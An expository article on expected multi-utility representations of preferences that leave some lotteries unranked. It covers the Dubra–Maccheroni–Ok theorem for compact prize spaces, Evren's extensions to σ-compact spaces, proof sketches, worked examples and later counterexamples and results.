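# Evren's existence theorem for expected multi-utility representations

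## Preferences that leave some options unranked, and the theorem for compact prize spaces

An expected multi-utility representation describes a preference over risky options with several utility functions instead of one. Decision theorists use it for preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked. For example, a person may compare two careers, or two medical treatments, without judging either one better or the two equally good. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed that every such preference has this kind of representation if it satisfies two standard axioms and the set of possible prizes is compact, as the interval from 0 to 1 is and the whole real line is not. Özgür Evren's *On the existence of expected multi-utility representations* (2008) extended the result beyond compact sets. Both theorems build on the classical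 expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern but drop its assumption that every two options can be ranked.

### Lotteries, axioms and the classical theorem

The prize space X is the set of riskless outcomes, such as sums of money. A lottery is a probability measure on X, and a simple lottery puts all its probability on finitely many prizes. The mixture λp + (1 − λ)q of two lotteries p and q is the lottery that runs p with probability λ and q otherwise.

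X is a metric space, meaning that it has a distance between prizes. It is compact if every sequence of prizes has a subsequence that converges to a prize in X. A sequence of lotteries pₙ converges to a lottery p if, for every bounded continuous function on X, its expectation under pₙ converges to its expectation under p.

Write p ≽ q for "p is at least as good as q". The relation ≽ is a preorder if it is reflexive (every lottery is at least as good as itself) and transitive (p ≽ q and q ≽ r together give p ≽ r). When p ≽ q holds and q ≽ p does not, p is strictly better, written p ≻ q. When both hold, the agent is indifferent. When neither holds, p and q are incomparable, and the agent has a preferential gap between them. Three further axioms matter:

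- Completeness: no two lotteries are incomparable.
- Independence: p ≽ q exactly when λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r, for every third lottery r and every λ above 0 and up to 1. A preorder that satisfies this axiom is called affine.
- Closedness: the preference survives limits. If pₙ ≽ qₙ for every n, and pₙ tends to p while qₙ tends to q, then p ≽ q.

Closedness excludes some views about value. Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, gives the example of Pascal's wager, in which any positive chance of salvation beats every worldly lottery. As that chance shrinks to zero, closedness would make the worst worldly lottery at least as good as the best one, which is absurd, so such a wagerer must violate the axiom.

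The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences that satisfy all three. As Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, state it, X may be any separable metric space (one with a countable dense subset), and ≽ is a complete, closed and affine preorder if and only if the expectation of some bounded continuous function u on X reproduces its whole ranking:

p ≽ q if and only if E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q),

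where E(u, p) is the expectation of u under p. The function u is unique up to multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant. The original proof, from 1947, dealt with finite X; Hara and colleagues trace the general version to a 1972 paper by Grandmont.

### Doubts about completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern were not sure of the completeness axiom. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), they granted that a person may not always be able to decide between two alternatives, and remarked that dropping the axiom leads to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility". They thought this more complicated and less satisfactory, and did not develop it. In another passage, quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas's *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), they called it "very dubious" whether completeness is an appropriate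 or even convenient idealisation.

The game theorist Robert Aumann gave the first systematic theory without the axiom in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He held that all the axioms misdescribe real people, but that only completeness is hard to accept even as a standard for rational people. He doubted that rationality requires a person to settle every comparison. Some comparisons concern situations the person will never face, and others are too complex for a considered judgement. Someone may also prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefer the lottery when the odds are reversed, and decline to name the exact odds at which the two are equally good.

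He kept a single utility function but tied it less tightly to the preference. An Aumann utility is a function w on X such that

p ≻ q implies E(w, p) > E(w, q), and indifference between p and q implies E(w, p) = E(w, q).

These implications hold in only one direction. Expectations are real numbers, so w ranks every pair of lotteries, including the pairs that the agent leaves unranked. Agents who leave different pairs unranked may share the same w, so someone who knows only w cannot tell which of its rankings the agent holds.

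In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that Theorem B of his 1962 paper was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference, or if a stronger assumption replaces his weak version of continuity.

### A set of utilities in place of one

The alternative is to keep the "if and only if" of the classical theorem and give up the single function. A set U of functions on X is an expected multi-utility representation of ≽ if, for all lotteries p and q,

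p ≽ q if and only if E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q) for every u in U.

Hara and colleagues picture the agent as a group of "rational selves", each an ordinary expected utility maximiser. The agent ranks lottery p at least as high as lottery q when every self does, and leaves them unranked when some selves strictly prefer p and others strictly prefer q. Applied probabilists had long worked with orderings of this form. The best-known is first-order stochastic dominance, which ranks one money lottery at least as high as another when every increasing utility function gives it at least as high an expected utility.

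A small example shows how the definition works. Take three prizes: A, a slightly worse version of A called A⁻, and a quite different prize B. Let U contain two utilities with these values:

| Lottery | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| A⁻ | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| Even chance of A or B | 1 | 1.5 |

The agent strictly prefers A to A⁻, since A is better under both utilities. A and B are incomparable, because A is better under u₁ and B is better under u₂. A⁻ and B are incomparable for the same reason. The agent therefore cannot be indifferent between A and B, because transitivity would then require her to prefer B to A⁻.

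The last row is less obvious. The even chance of A or B does as well as A⁻ on u₁ and better on u₂. The agent therefore strictly prefers it to A⁻, although u₁ ties the two, and although B, which is one of its two possible results, is no better than A⁻. (A strict preference that some of the utilities miss, as u₁ does here, is a complication that later theorems address.)

Aumann utilities for this preference are easy to find, but they can rank A⁻ and B differently. The sum u₁ + u₂ gives A, A⁻ and B the values 3, 1 and 2, so it ranks B above A⁻. The function 3u₁ + u₂ gives them 7, 3 and 2, so it ranks A⁻ above B. Both respect every strict preference in the example. An agent choosing between A⁻ and B must take B when maximising the first function and A⁻ when maximising the second, although the preference permits either choice. In general, maximising an Aumann utility leads to an option that no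 available option beats, but it does not identify all such options, whereas the whole set U does.

### The Dubra–Maccheroni–Ok theorem

The theorem of 2004 identifies the preferences that have such a representation when the prize space is compact. Let X be a compact metric space, and let ≽ be a preorder on the lotteries over X. Then ≽ satisfies independence and closedness if and only if there is a closed and convex set U of continuous functions on X such that

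p ≽ q if and only if E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q) for every u in U.

The axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's without completeness, and the conclusion differs only in using a set U of utility functions instead of a single one. This set may have to be infinite, as it does for stochastic dominance. Hara and colleagues note that one can always choose U to be compact.

A common but weaker version of the continuity axiom lets only one of the two lotteries vary. It requires that, for each fixed q, the lotteries at least as good as q form a closed set, and so do those that q is at least as good as. Dubra and colleagues did not know whether this version would suffice, except when X is finite. They saw little conceptual difference between the two conditions, and some textbooks use the stronger one to define continuity.

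For uniqueness, let ⟨U⟩ be the closure of the set of all functions obtained by adding any constant to a finite sum of non-negative multiples of members of U. This is a closed convex cone, meaning a closed convex set that contains every non-negative multiple of its members. Two non-empty sets U and V of bounded continuous functions represent the same preference if and only if ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩. This uniqueness result holds on any metric space, compact or not, provided one takes the closure in the right topology (for compact X, uniform convergence will do).

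In the example, adding u₁ + u₂ to the set doesn't change the preference it represents, because the sum already lies in ⟨U⟩. Neither does replacing u₁ by 3u₁ + 5. With a single utility, the clause reduces to the classical one, which lets us choose the unit and zero freely. When there are several utilities, we can choose the unit of each one separately. The preference therefore doesn't determine how many units of u₁ are worth one unit of u₂, and it contains no hidden weights that an observer could use to settle the choice between A and B.

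The theorem also yields an Aumann utility. Since X is compact, the continuous functions on it form a separable space, so U has a countable dense subset {v₁, v₂, …}. We can scale each vₙ by a positive constant so that its absolute value never exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, and then sum the scaled functions. If p ≻ q, every term gives p at least as high an expectation as q and at least one gives it a higher expectation, so the sum also gives p a higher expectation. The set U therefore determines an Aumann utility and also identifies which pairs are unranked.

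### How the proof works, and where compactness enters

Any preference with a representation of this form satisfies independence and closedness, because expectations preserve mixtures and limits. The converse is harder because the utilities must be constructed from the preference alone. Manolo (2002) constructs them geometrically in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, an earlier version of the same paper under a pseudonym.

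The first step turns the preference into a single object. The difference p − q of two lotteries is a signed measure: it assigns positive mass where p is more likely and negative mass where q is, and the total is zero. The positive cone C is the set of all λ(p − q) with λ > 0 and p ≽ q. Independence makes C convex. It also ensures that C loses no information, so that p ≽ q exactly when p − q lies in C. To see why, suppose that p − q = λ(r − s) for some r ≽ s. Rearranging and dividing by 1 + λ gives

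(p + λs)/(1 + λ) = (q + λr)/(1 + λ) ≽ (q + λs)/(1 + λ),

where the last comparison replaces r by s and so follows from independence. The two ends are mixtures of p and q with the same lottery s in the same proportion. Independence lets us strip s away, which leaves p ≽ q.

Manolo assumes only half of the independence axiom, that mixing preserves a preference, and uses closedness to derive the other half, that removing a common component also preserves it. Suppose that mixing p with r is at least as good as mixing q with r in the same proportions. By closedness, there is a largest weight α on p and q for which this holds. A further round of mixing shows that the comparison also holds at weight 2α/(1 + α), which is larger than α unless α = 1. Since α is the largest such weight, α = 1 and p ≽ q.

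For the three prizes, each difference between lotteries can be written as a triple of changes in the probabilities of A, A⁻ and B. Each triple's entries sum to zero, so the triples lie in a plane, and C is a wedge in that plane. One edge points along (1, −2, 1), which is the preference for an even chance of A or B over A⁻, and u₁ is constant along it. The other points along (2, −1, −1), which is the preference for A over an even chance of A⁻ or B, and u₂ is constant along it. These two preferences generate all the others. For example, the two vectors add up to (3, −3, 0), three times the difference between A and A⁻, which gives the preference for A over A⁻.

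The second step shows that C is closed, and this is where the proof needs compactness. A closed preference is not enough, because a sequence λₙ(pₙ − qₙ) in C may converge even though the multipliers λₙ grow without bound, if pₙ and qₙ approach each other. We can cancel whatever pₙ and qₙ have in common and rescale to write each member of the sequence as κₙ(rₙ − wₙ), where rₙ and wₙ are lotteries that put their mass on disjoint sets and rₙ ≽ wₙ still holds. Since rₙ and wₙ stay a fixed distance apart, the Banach–Steinhaus theorem bounds the numbers κₙ, so some subsequence of them converges.

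The argument also requires the lotteries rₙ and wₙ to have convergent subsequences. They do when X is compact, because the set of lotteries over X is then compact too. Since the preference is closed, the limits of these subsequences satisfy the same ranking as rₙ ≽ wₙ, and the limit of the original sequence lies in C. This argument fails on the real line because the lotteries that pay 1 for certain, 2 for certain, 3 for certain and so on have no convergent subsequence.

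The same step uses compactness a second time. So far the argument covers only limits of sequences, and the next step requires C to be closed in a stronger topological sense. The Krein–Šmulian theorem shows that closure under limits of sequences is enough. It applies because, for compact X, the signed measures are exactly the continuous linear functionals on the space of continuous functions.

The last step is to find the utilities. Suppose that p ≽ q fails. Then p − q lies outside the closed convex cone C, so by the Hahn–Banach theorem there is a hyperplane through the origin with C on one side and p − q strictly on the other. This hyperplane corresponds to a continuous function v on X whose integral is non-negative against every member of C and negative against p − q. So v has at least as high an expectation under r as under s whenever r ≽ s, but a lower expectation under p than under q.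 The set U consists of all continuous functions on X whose integral against every member of C is non-negative. In the example, u₁ serves as v when p is B and q is A⁻, and u₂ does when p is A⁻ and q is B.

The classical theorem holds for many prize spaces that are not compact. Manolo left open whether the multi-utility theorem could be extended to these spaces, and named the closedness of C as the main difficulty.

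## What Evren proved for prize spaces that are not compact

Many natural prize spaces are not compact. Amounts of money with no upper or lower limit form the real line. The possible histories of a game that may last any finite number of rounds form an infinite list, and a sequence that runs through the list never converges to any member of it. Evren's theorem covers both cases because both spaces are σ-compact, meaning that each is a union of countably many compact sets. The real line is the union of the intervals from −n to n, and the list is the union of its one-element subsets. Some spaces are not σ-compact, such as the space of all continuous income paths over a year.

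Evren could not simply restate the 2004 theorem for a larger X. When prizes are unbounded, the closedness axiom excludes some very ordinary preferences.

### What closedness excludes when prizes are unbounded

Let the prizes be the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, …, and take an agent who maximises the expected number, so that u(n) = n. Let qₖ be the lottery that pays k with probability 1/k and 0 otherwise. Its expectation is 1 for every k, so the agent is indifferent between qₖ and a sure 1. But for any bounded function f,

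E(f, qₖ) = (1 − 1/k) f(0) + f(k)/k,

which tends to f(0) as k grows. So qₖ converges to a sure 0, and closedness would make a sure 0 at least as good as a sure 1. This agent has a single utility function and ranks every pair of lotteries with a finite expectation, yet her preference is not closed.

Risk aversion causes the same problem. Suppose a person regards any sure amount as at least as good as every lottery with that amount as its mean. Then she regards losing 1 for certain as at least as good as losing k with probability 1/k. As k grows, these lotteries converge to losing nothing, so closedness would make a sure loss of 1 at least as good as no loss. Ok and Weaver (2021), in *Lipschitz Bernoulli Utility Functions*, make the same point using the utility function. The classical theorem gives a bounded utility function, and risk aversion makes it concave, but a bounded concave function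 on the whole real line is constant.

Unbounded utilities also leave some lotteries without a finite expected utility. If u is unbounded above, there are prizes xₖ with u(xₖ) ≥ 2ᵏ, and the lottery that gives xₖ with probability 2⁻ᵏ has infinite expected utility. So a theory that ranks lotteries by finite expected utilities must either use only bounded utilities or exclude some lotteries. Evren's paper contains results of both kinds.

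### The theorem for lotteries with compact support

A lottery has compact support if it gives probability one to some compact set of prizes. On the real line, this means that the lottery's possible gains and losses are bounded. As Ok and Weaver report Evren's theorem, if X is a σ-compact metric space and ≽ is an affine preorder on the lotteries with compact support, then a set of continuous utilities represents ≽. They leave the continuity condition implicit, but the theorem needs one. In *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, Evren (2012) lists the 2008 theorem among results for closed preorders.

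The notion of convergence also has to change, because restricting the lotteries does not by itself solve the problem of the previous section. Each qₖ has only two possible prizes, so it has compact support, and the sequence still converges to a sure 0 under the old notion. Under the new notion, pₙ converges to p when E(u, pₙ) tends to E(u, p) for every continuous function u on X, bounded or not. These expectations are all finite, because a continuous function is bounded on any compact set. The lotteries qₖ no longer converge to a sure 0, because u(n) = n is now included and its expectation stays at 1 instead of tending to 0.

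With this notion of convergence, the theorem reads as follows. A preorder ≽ on the lotteries with compact support satisfies independence and closedness if and only if there is a set U of continuous functions on X, possibly unbounded, such that

p ≽ q if and only if E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q) for every u in U.

On the real line, pₙ converges to p in the new sense exactly when all the lotteries lie within one bounded interval and converge in the ordinary sense. To see why they must share an interval, suppose that they do not. Then, after passing to a subsequence and reversing the sign of the prizes if necessary, we can find numbers xₙ that increase without limit such that pₙ gives probability aₙ > 0 to prizes above xₙ. Choose a continuous, non-negative, increasing function u with u(xₙ) ≥ n/aₙ for every n. Then E(u, pₙ) ≥ n, so these expectations cannot converge. Closedness therefore requires only that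 the preference be preserved in limits of lotteries within each bounded range of prizes. The agent with u(n) = n meets this requirement, and a risk-averse person can too.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024) use the same setting, with compactly supported lotteries over bundles of k goods and continuous utilities. Evren's theorem is limited to sets X that are metric spaces. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by sets of scalar-valued functions*, object that a set of outcomes may have no natural notion of distance.

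### A full proof for the whole numbers

The whole numbers are the easiest case. If an affine preorder ≽ on all lotteries over the whole numbers is closed in the ordinary sense, then a set of bounded utilities represents it.

The proof starts from the fact that, on the whole numbers, ordinary convergence and convergence in total variation are the same. If pₙ converges to p in the ordinary sense, then pₙ(j) tends to p(j) for each j, because every function on the whole numbers is continuous, including the one that is 1 at j and 0 elsewhere. For any ε > 0, there is an m such that p gives probability less than ε to the numbers above m. For large n, the differences |pₙ(j) − p(j)| with j ≤ m add up to less than ε, so pₙ gives probability less than 2ε to the numbers above m. The sum of |pₙ(j) − p(j)| over all j, which measures distance in total variation, is then less than 4ε.

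Let C be the positive cone of ≽. To show that C is closed in total variation, let μₙ be a sequence in C that converges to μ. If μ = 0, it lies in C because p ≽ p. Otherwise, let μₙ⁺ and μₙ⁻ be the positive and negative parts of μₙ, so that μₙ = μₙ⁺ − μₙ⁻. Cutting two numbers off at zero never moves them further apart, so μₙ⁺ converges to μ⁺ and μₙ⁻ to μ⁻.

The entries of μₙ sum to zero, so its two parts have the same total mass mₙ, which tends to the mass m > 0 of μ⁺. For large n we can therefore divide by mₙ to obtain two lotteries:

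rₙ = μₙ⁺/mₙ and wₙ = μₙ⁻/mₙ.

Since rₙ − wₙ = μₙ/mₙ lies in C, independence gives rₙ ≽ wₙ. The lotteries rₙ and wₙ converge to r = μ⁺/m and w = μ⁻/m, respectively. Closedness then gives r ≽ w, so μ = m(r − w) lies in C. The proof for the compact case had to use the compactness of X to extract convergent subsequences of rₙ and wₙ, but here the sequences themselves converge.

It remains to find the utilities. Suppose that p ≽ q fails, so that p − q lies outside C. Since C is a closed convex cone in the space of absolutely summable sequences, the Hahn–Banach theorem supplies a continuous linear functional on that space that is non-negative on C and negative at p − q. Every such functional has the form

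μ ↦ Σⱼ v(j) μ(j)

for some bounded function v. As in the compact case, it follows that the set U of all bounded v that are non-negative on C in this sense represents ≽, which completes the proof.

The argument doesn't use the order or size of the numbers, so it applies to any countable prize space whose points are isolated from one another, such as the finite histories of a game with finitely many moves per round. It also works if we allow only simple lotteries, because r and w have finitely many non-zero entries when the limit μ does, and the rest of the proof stays the same.

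Proposition 2 of Evren's paper applies to prize spaces that are not compact. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, describes it as a weaker version of his own theorem for simple lotteries over countable prize sets, and notes that Evren used Banach space techniques. Leonetti also reports that Evren was interested in simple lotteries because they describe games in which the players and nature can use only simple strategies.

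The proof breaks down on the real line because ordinary convergence is weaker there. The lottery that gives 1/n for certain converges to the one that gives 0 for certain, so their difference converges to zero. But the positive and negative parts of that difference each have mass 1 for every n, so they don't converge to the parts of the limit, which are zero. Requiring convergence in total variation would avoid this, but then the separating functional might not be the expectation of any continuous function.

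### The σ-compact case

The following argument is a reconstruction from standard duality theory, and Evren's proof may differ. It applies when X contains compact sets K₁ ⊂ K₂ ⊂ … such that every compact subset of X lies inside one of them. On the real line, the intervals [−n, n] have this property.

The preference restricted to lotteries on Kₙ is affine and closed, and Kₙ is compact, so the Dubra–Maccheroni–Ok proof shows that the restricted preference has a closed positive cone Cₙ. The cone C of the whole preference is the union of all the Cₙ. Any member of C supported on Kₙ is already in Cₙ, because its positive and negative parts are also supported on Kₙ and, after rescaling, are two lotteries that the preference ranks.

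The 2004 theorem gives a set of utilities for each Kₙ separately, but the representation needs functions defined on all of X. A utility that respects the preference on K₁ may need a small adjustment before it can be extended to one that respects the preference on K₂, then another for K₃, and so on. The Fréchet-space version of the Krein–Šmulian theorem handles all these adjustments at once.

A Fréchet space is a complete space whose topology comes from countably many ways of measuring size. The continuous functions on X form such a space if we measure a function's size by its largest absolute value on each Kₙ. The continuous linear functionals on this space are the integrals against signed measures with compact support, and the difference between two of our lotteries is such a measure. According to the theorem, a convex set of these measures is closed if, for every n and every bound B, its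 members on Kₙ with total variation at most B form a closed set. For the cone C, these members are the elements of Cₙ with total variation at most B. They form a closed set because Cₙ is closed, so C is closed too.

The Hahn–Banach step is the same as before, except that the separating functional is now integration against a continuous function v on X. This v need not be bounded, so utilities such as u(x) = x are allowed.

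McCarthy and colleagues prove a general principle behind such arguments. An affine preorder has a representation by a set of real-valued, mixture-preserving functions exactly when the preorder's positive cone is weakly closed, meaning closed in the topology that all linear functionals generate. To prove a particular theorem, one must still show that an axiom about preferences makes the cone closed and that the separating functionals are expectations of utilities of the desired kind.

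Countability matters in the reconstruction because the functions on X form a Fréchet space only if there are countably many compact sets such that every compact subset of X lies in one of them. Some σ-compact spaces, such as the rational numbers, have no such sequence of sets, and the argument would need a further step for them. Ok and Weaver's statement of the theorem includes these spaces.

### Bounded preferences over all lotteries

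Lotteries with compact support exclude some standard models of risk, such as normal and exponential distributions, which give positive probability to arbitrarily large amounts. *On the existence of expected multi-utility representations* extends the representation to all lotteries over the prize space when the preference is bounded. Some extra condition is necessary because, as Ok and Weaver point out, the 2004 axioms do not guarantee continuous utilities even when X is the real line.

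There is a short proof if "bounded" means that there are prizes b and z such that b is at least as good as every lottery and every lottery is at least as good as z. For example, a patient might regard full recovery as the best possible outcome and death as the worst, however many outcomes lie between them. If the preference over all lotteries is also affine and closed in the ordinary sense, then by the theorem for compact support, a set U of continuous utilities represents it on the lotteries with compact support. Each u in U satisfies u(z) ≤ u(x) ≤ u(b) for every prize x, so u is bounded and has a finite expectation under every lottery.

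To compare two arbitrary lotteries p and q, let K₁ ⊂ K₂ ⊂ … be compact sets whose union is X. Let pₙ be p with all the probability outside Kₙ moved to b, and let qₙ be q with all the probability outside Kₙ moved to z. Both have compact support. The moved probability shrinks to zero as n grows, so pₙ converges to p and qₙ to q.

Suppose that p ≽ q. Moving probability to the best prize cannot make a lottery worse, and moving it to the worst prize cannot make it better, so

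pₙ ≽ p ≽ q ≽ qₙ.

Hence E(u, pₙ) ≥ E(u, qₙ) for every u in U, and in the limit E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q). For the converse, suppose that E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q) for every u in U. Then

E(u, pₙ) ≥ E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q) ≥ E(u, qₙ)

for every u in U, so pₙ ≽ qₙ, and closedness gives p ≽ q. The same set U therefore represents the preference over all lotteries.

### Monotone and risk-averse preferences

Evren's paper also covers monotone and risk-averse preferences. A preference over money is monotone if more money for certain is at least as good as less. Comparing sure amounts shows that a preference on the real line with such a representation is monotone exactly when every u in U is non-decreasing. It is risk-averse exactly when u(m) ≥ E(u, p) for every u in U and every lottery p with mean m, which by Jensen's inequality is equivalent to every u in U being concave. An agent can therefore be risk-averse without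 having settled on one degree of risk aversion.

For example, let U contain u₁(x) = x and u₂(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, which are both increasing and concave. Suppose this agent chooses between a sure amount and a lottery with an even chance of 0 or 3. The lottery is worth the same as a sure 1.5 under u₁ and a sure 0.64 or so under u₂. The agent prefers the lottery to any sure amount below about 0.64, and prefers any sure amount above 1.5 to the lottery. For sure amounts in between, she has a preferential gap. Neither utility is bounded on the real line, so the preference fits the theorem for compact support but violates closedness over all lotteries.

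For preferences that a single utility represents, monotonicity can partly replace a continuity axiom. Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper (2011) assume that the preference respects first-order stochastic dominance instead of assuming weak continuity. They show that an affine preference order over lotteries on an interval then has an expected utility representation with a non-decreasing utility.

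## Where the representation fails, and what later theorems added

Evren's theorems need a restriction such as compact support or boundedness. Hara and colleagues credit Evren's 2008 paper with showing that the 2004 theorem fails if the prize space is merely separable and the utilities must be continuous. They exclude from this claim the case where utilities need only be Borel measurable, a weak condition that allows jumps.

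### A closed preference on the real line with no continuous representation

The following example on the real line is a reconstruction, and Evren's own may differ. For positive integers n and k, let L(n, k) be the lottery that pays −1, 1/k or 2ⁿ3ᵏ with probabilities in the ratio 1 : n : 1/n. Suppose an agent considers every L(n, k) and every sure gain of 1/k at least as good as a sure 0, and makes only the further comparisons that follow from these. Let [x] be the lottery that pays x for certain. Then p ≽ q exactly when p − q is a finite or infinite sum of non-negative multiples of the differences L(n, k) − [0] and [1/k] − [0].

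This agent does not regard a sure loss of 1 as at least as good as 0. Only the lotteries L(n, k) put probability on −1, and each of them also puts some on 2ⁿ3ᵏ, where [−1] − [0] has no mass. Yet every bounded continuous utility u that respects her comparisons ranks −1 at least as high as 0. To see this, set u(0) = 0 and let B be a bound on the absolute value of u. Since L(n, k) ≽ [0],

u(−1) + n u(1/k) + u(2ⁿ3ᵏ)/n ≥ 0.

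For fixed n, as k grows, the second term tends to zero because u is continuous, and the third is never more than B/n. So u(−1) ≥ −B/n for every n, which implies u(−1) ≥ 0. Only bounded utilities have a finite expectation under every lottery, so no set of continuous utilities represents this preference.

It remains to check that the preference is closed. Suppose that pᵢ ≽ qᵢ for every i, and that pᵢ and qᵢ converge. Closedness could fail if some of the mass at −1 survived in the limit after the lotteries L(n, k) that produced it had disappeared. The lotteries with n above N together put at most 1/N on −1, because each puts n times as much mass on 1/k as on −1, and the total mass on the gains 1/k is at most 1. Those with n up to N put at most N times as much mass on −1 as on the large prizes 2ⁿ3ᵏ, and a convergent sequence of lotteries cannot carry a fixed amount of probability off to infinity.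 So the comparisons that account for the mass at −1 survive in the limit. Any mass left over on a gain 1/k is a multiple of [1/k] − [0], which the preference already contains.

Two kinds of utility can rank −1 below 0 while respecting the agent's comparisons. One is discontinuous, such as the function equal to −1 at −1, 1 at every 1/k and 0 everywhere else. The other is continuous but unbounded, such as u(x) = x, which works because every L(n, k) has a positive mean. Evren's theorem for compact support allows continuous, unbounded utilities.

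### Unbounded utilities and the Lipschitz axiom

Ok and Weaver also allow unbounded utilities but exclude fewer lotteries. Their theorem covers all lotteries under which every Lipschitz function has a finite expectation. A function u is Lipschitz if some constant c satisfies |u(x) − u(y)| ≤ c·d(x, y) for all prizes x and y, where d is the distance between them. On the real line, the theorem covers exactly the lotteries with a finite mean, which include the normal and exponential distributions.

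Their axiom replaces closedness. It uses the Wasserstein distance W(p, q), the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn p into q. Suppose that q ≽ p fails. The axiom requires a number K > 0 such that, for all lotteries p′ and q′,

(1 − λ)q + λq′ ≽ (1 − λ)p + λp′ also fails whenever λ < K/(K + W(p′, q′)).

For example, an agent who maximises expected money prefers a sure 7 to a sure 5, and here K = 2. Let p′ be a sure 0 and q′ a sure 98. A chance λ of getting 98 instead of 0 makes up for the lower sure amount only if λ is at least 2/(2 + 98), or 2%. The axiom sets a limit of this form for every pair, so a very small chance of a moderate improvement never makes up for a definite shortfall.

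On any separable metric space, an affine preorder on these lotteries satisfies the axiom if and only if a set of Lipschitz utilities represents it. The proof is shorter than in the compact case because the axiom restates that the positive cone C is closed. If we measure the size of s(q′ − p′) by s·W(p′, q′) and set λ = s/(1 + s), the condition on λ becomes s·W(p′, q′) < K, and the failed comparison means that (q − p) + s(q′ − p′) lies outside C. So whenever q − p is outside C, everything within distance K of it is outside too, and C is closed. The Hahn–Banach theorem then gives a separating continuous linear functional, and the continuous linear functionals for this measure of size are exactly the expectations of Lipschitz functions.

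First-order stochastic dominance satisfies the axiom, but maximising the expected square root of wealth violates it, because the square root becomes arbitrarily steep near zero. The axiom also depends on how distance between prizes is measured, whereas closedness depends only on which sequences of prizes converge.

### How much continuity the theorem needs

McCarthy and colleagues study a much weaker condition, mixture continuity, which requires that q ≽ r whenever αp + (1 − α)q is strictly better than r for every α in (0, 1]. This condition concerns only limits along straight lines between two lotteries, so it needs no notion of distance between prizes. Every preference with a multi-utility representation satisfies it. Whether the converse holds depends on the dimension of the space of lotteries. For simple lotteries over an infinite prize set, that dimension is countable exactly when the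 prize set is.

Mixture continuity and independence guarantee a representation in countable dimension, but in every uncountable dimension some preference satisfies both and has no representation. McCarthy and colleagues adapt their counterexample from work by the mathematician Victor Klee, and Leonetti gives a version for lotteries. Suppose there are uncountably many prizes, arranged in pairs b and b′, with one pair, a and a′, singled out. For every finite set A of m other pairs, the agent finds a lottery with weight 1 on a and weight 1/m² on each b in A at least as good as the lottery that puts the same weights on a′ and the corresponding b′. She makes only the further comparisons that independence and transitivity require.

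Let g(b) = u(b) − u(b′) for a utility u that respects these comparisons. Then for every such set A,

g(a) + (1/m²) Σ g(b) ≥ 0, where the sum runs over the pairs in A.

Suppose g(a) is negative, and rescale u so that g(a) = −1. The sum over any m pairs must then be at least m². Since there are uncountably many pairs, some whole number N satisfies g(b) ≤ N for infinitely many of them. Choose N + 1 of these. Their sum is at most N(N + 1), which is less than (N + 1)² and so contradicts the bound. Every utility that respects the comparisons therefore ranks a at least as high as a′. The agent does not, because each of her comparisons also involves other pairs.

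Her preference is still mixture continuous, because any finite set of prizes involves only finitely many of her comparisons, and finitely many comparisons generate a closed cone. The contradiction would not arise with countably many pairs b₁, b₂, …. Setting g(bᵢ) = 2i works in that case, because the sum of g over any m different pairs is at least m(m + 1).

Leonetti (2025) used the same boundary to settle a question that Dubra and colleagues had left open, showing that the representation theorem for simple lotteries holds for every countable prize set and fails for every uncountable one. Here pₙ converges to p when E(u, pₙ) tends to E(u, p) for every function u on the prize set, continuous or not. The argument that confined convergent sequences on the real line to a bounded interval also shows that the lotteries in such a sequence use only finitely many prizes in total. Closedness therefore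 applies only within finite sets of prizes, and for affine preorders it is equivalent to mixture continuity.

The negative half is consistent with the 2004 theorem, which covers uncountable compact spaces such as the interval from 0 to 1, because more sequences converge in the 2004 sense, so closedness in that sense excludes more preferences. In the example, the total weight on the m extra pairs is m · 1/m² = 1/m. As m grows, the two lotteries converge in the 2004 sense to a for certain and a′ for certain, so closedness would require the agent to rank a at least as high as a′. They do not converge in Leonetti's sense, because some utility function grows fast enough across the prizes to offset the shrinking weights.

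McCarthy and colleagues conclude that mixture continuity cannot replace closedness in the 2004 theorem when the prize space is infinite. They leave open whether the intermediate condition, in which only one of the two lotteries varies, would suffice.

They also found an axiom that restores the representation in any dimension. Suppose that x ≽ y and s ≽ t. The first pair weakly dominates the second if, for some α strictly between 0 and 1,

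αx + (1 − α)t ≽ αy + (1 − α)s.

If the pair (x, y) weakly dominates (s, t), then in effect the gain from t to s is at most finitely many times as large as the gain from y to x. Countable domination requires a countable list of ranked pairs such that, for every ranked pair, the list contains a pair that weakly dominates it. Together with independence and mixture continuity, this condition guarantees a representation by mixture-preserving functions. For simple lotteries, these functions are the expectations of utilities.

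A preference with a best prize and a worst prize satisfies countable domination, because that pair dominates every other. The von Neumann–Morgenstern Archimedean axiom is much stronger, since it requires every strictly ranked pair to dominate every other ranked pair. Countable domination is sufficient but not necessary. For example, one infinite sequence of numbers can be ranked at least as high as another when each of its terms is at least as large as the corresponding term. The term in each position gives a utility, but no countable list of ranked pairs dominates all the rest.

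Another way to include uncountable prize sets is to strengthen continuity. Leonetti does this and proves a representation for every prize set, with utilities that are zero outside a countable set of prizes. He leaves open whether it would be enough to keep his notion of convergence but apply it to nets, which generalise sequences and can reach limits that sequences cannot. McCarthy and colleagues leave the corresponding question open for their more general spaces.

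### Strict preferences that some of the utilities miss

Even when a representation exists, maximising only one of its utilities can permit dominated choices. In the example with prizes A, A⁻ and B, u₁ gives A⁻ the same expected utility as an even chance of A or B, although the agent strictly prefers the even chance. If she can choose either of these or any mixture of the two, the even chance is her only undominated option, but maximising u₁ permits all of them, including A⁻.

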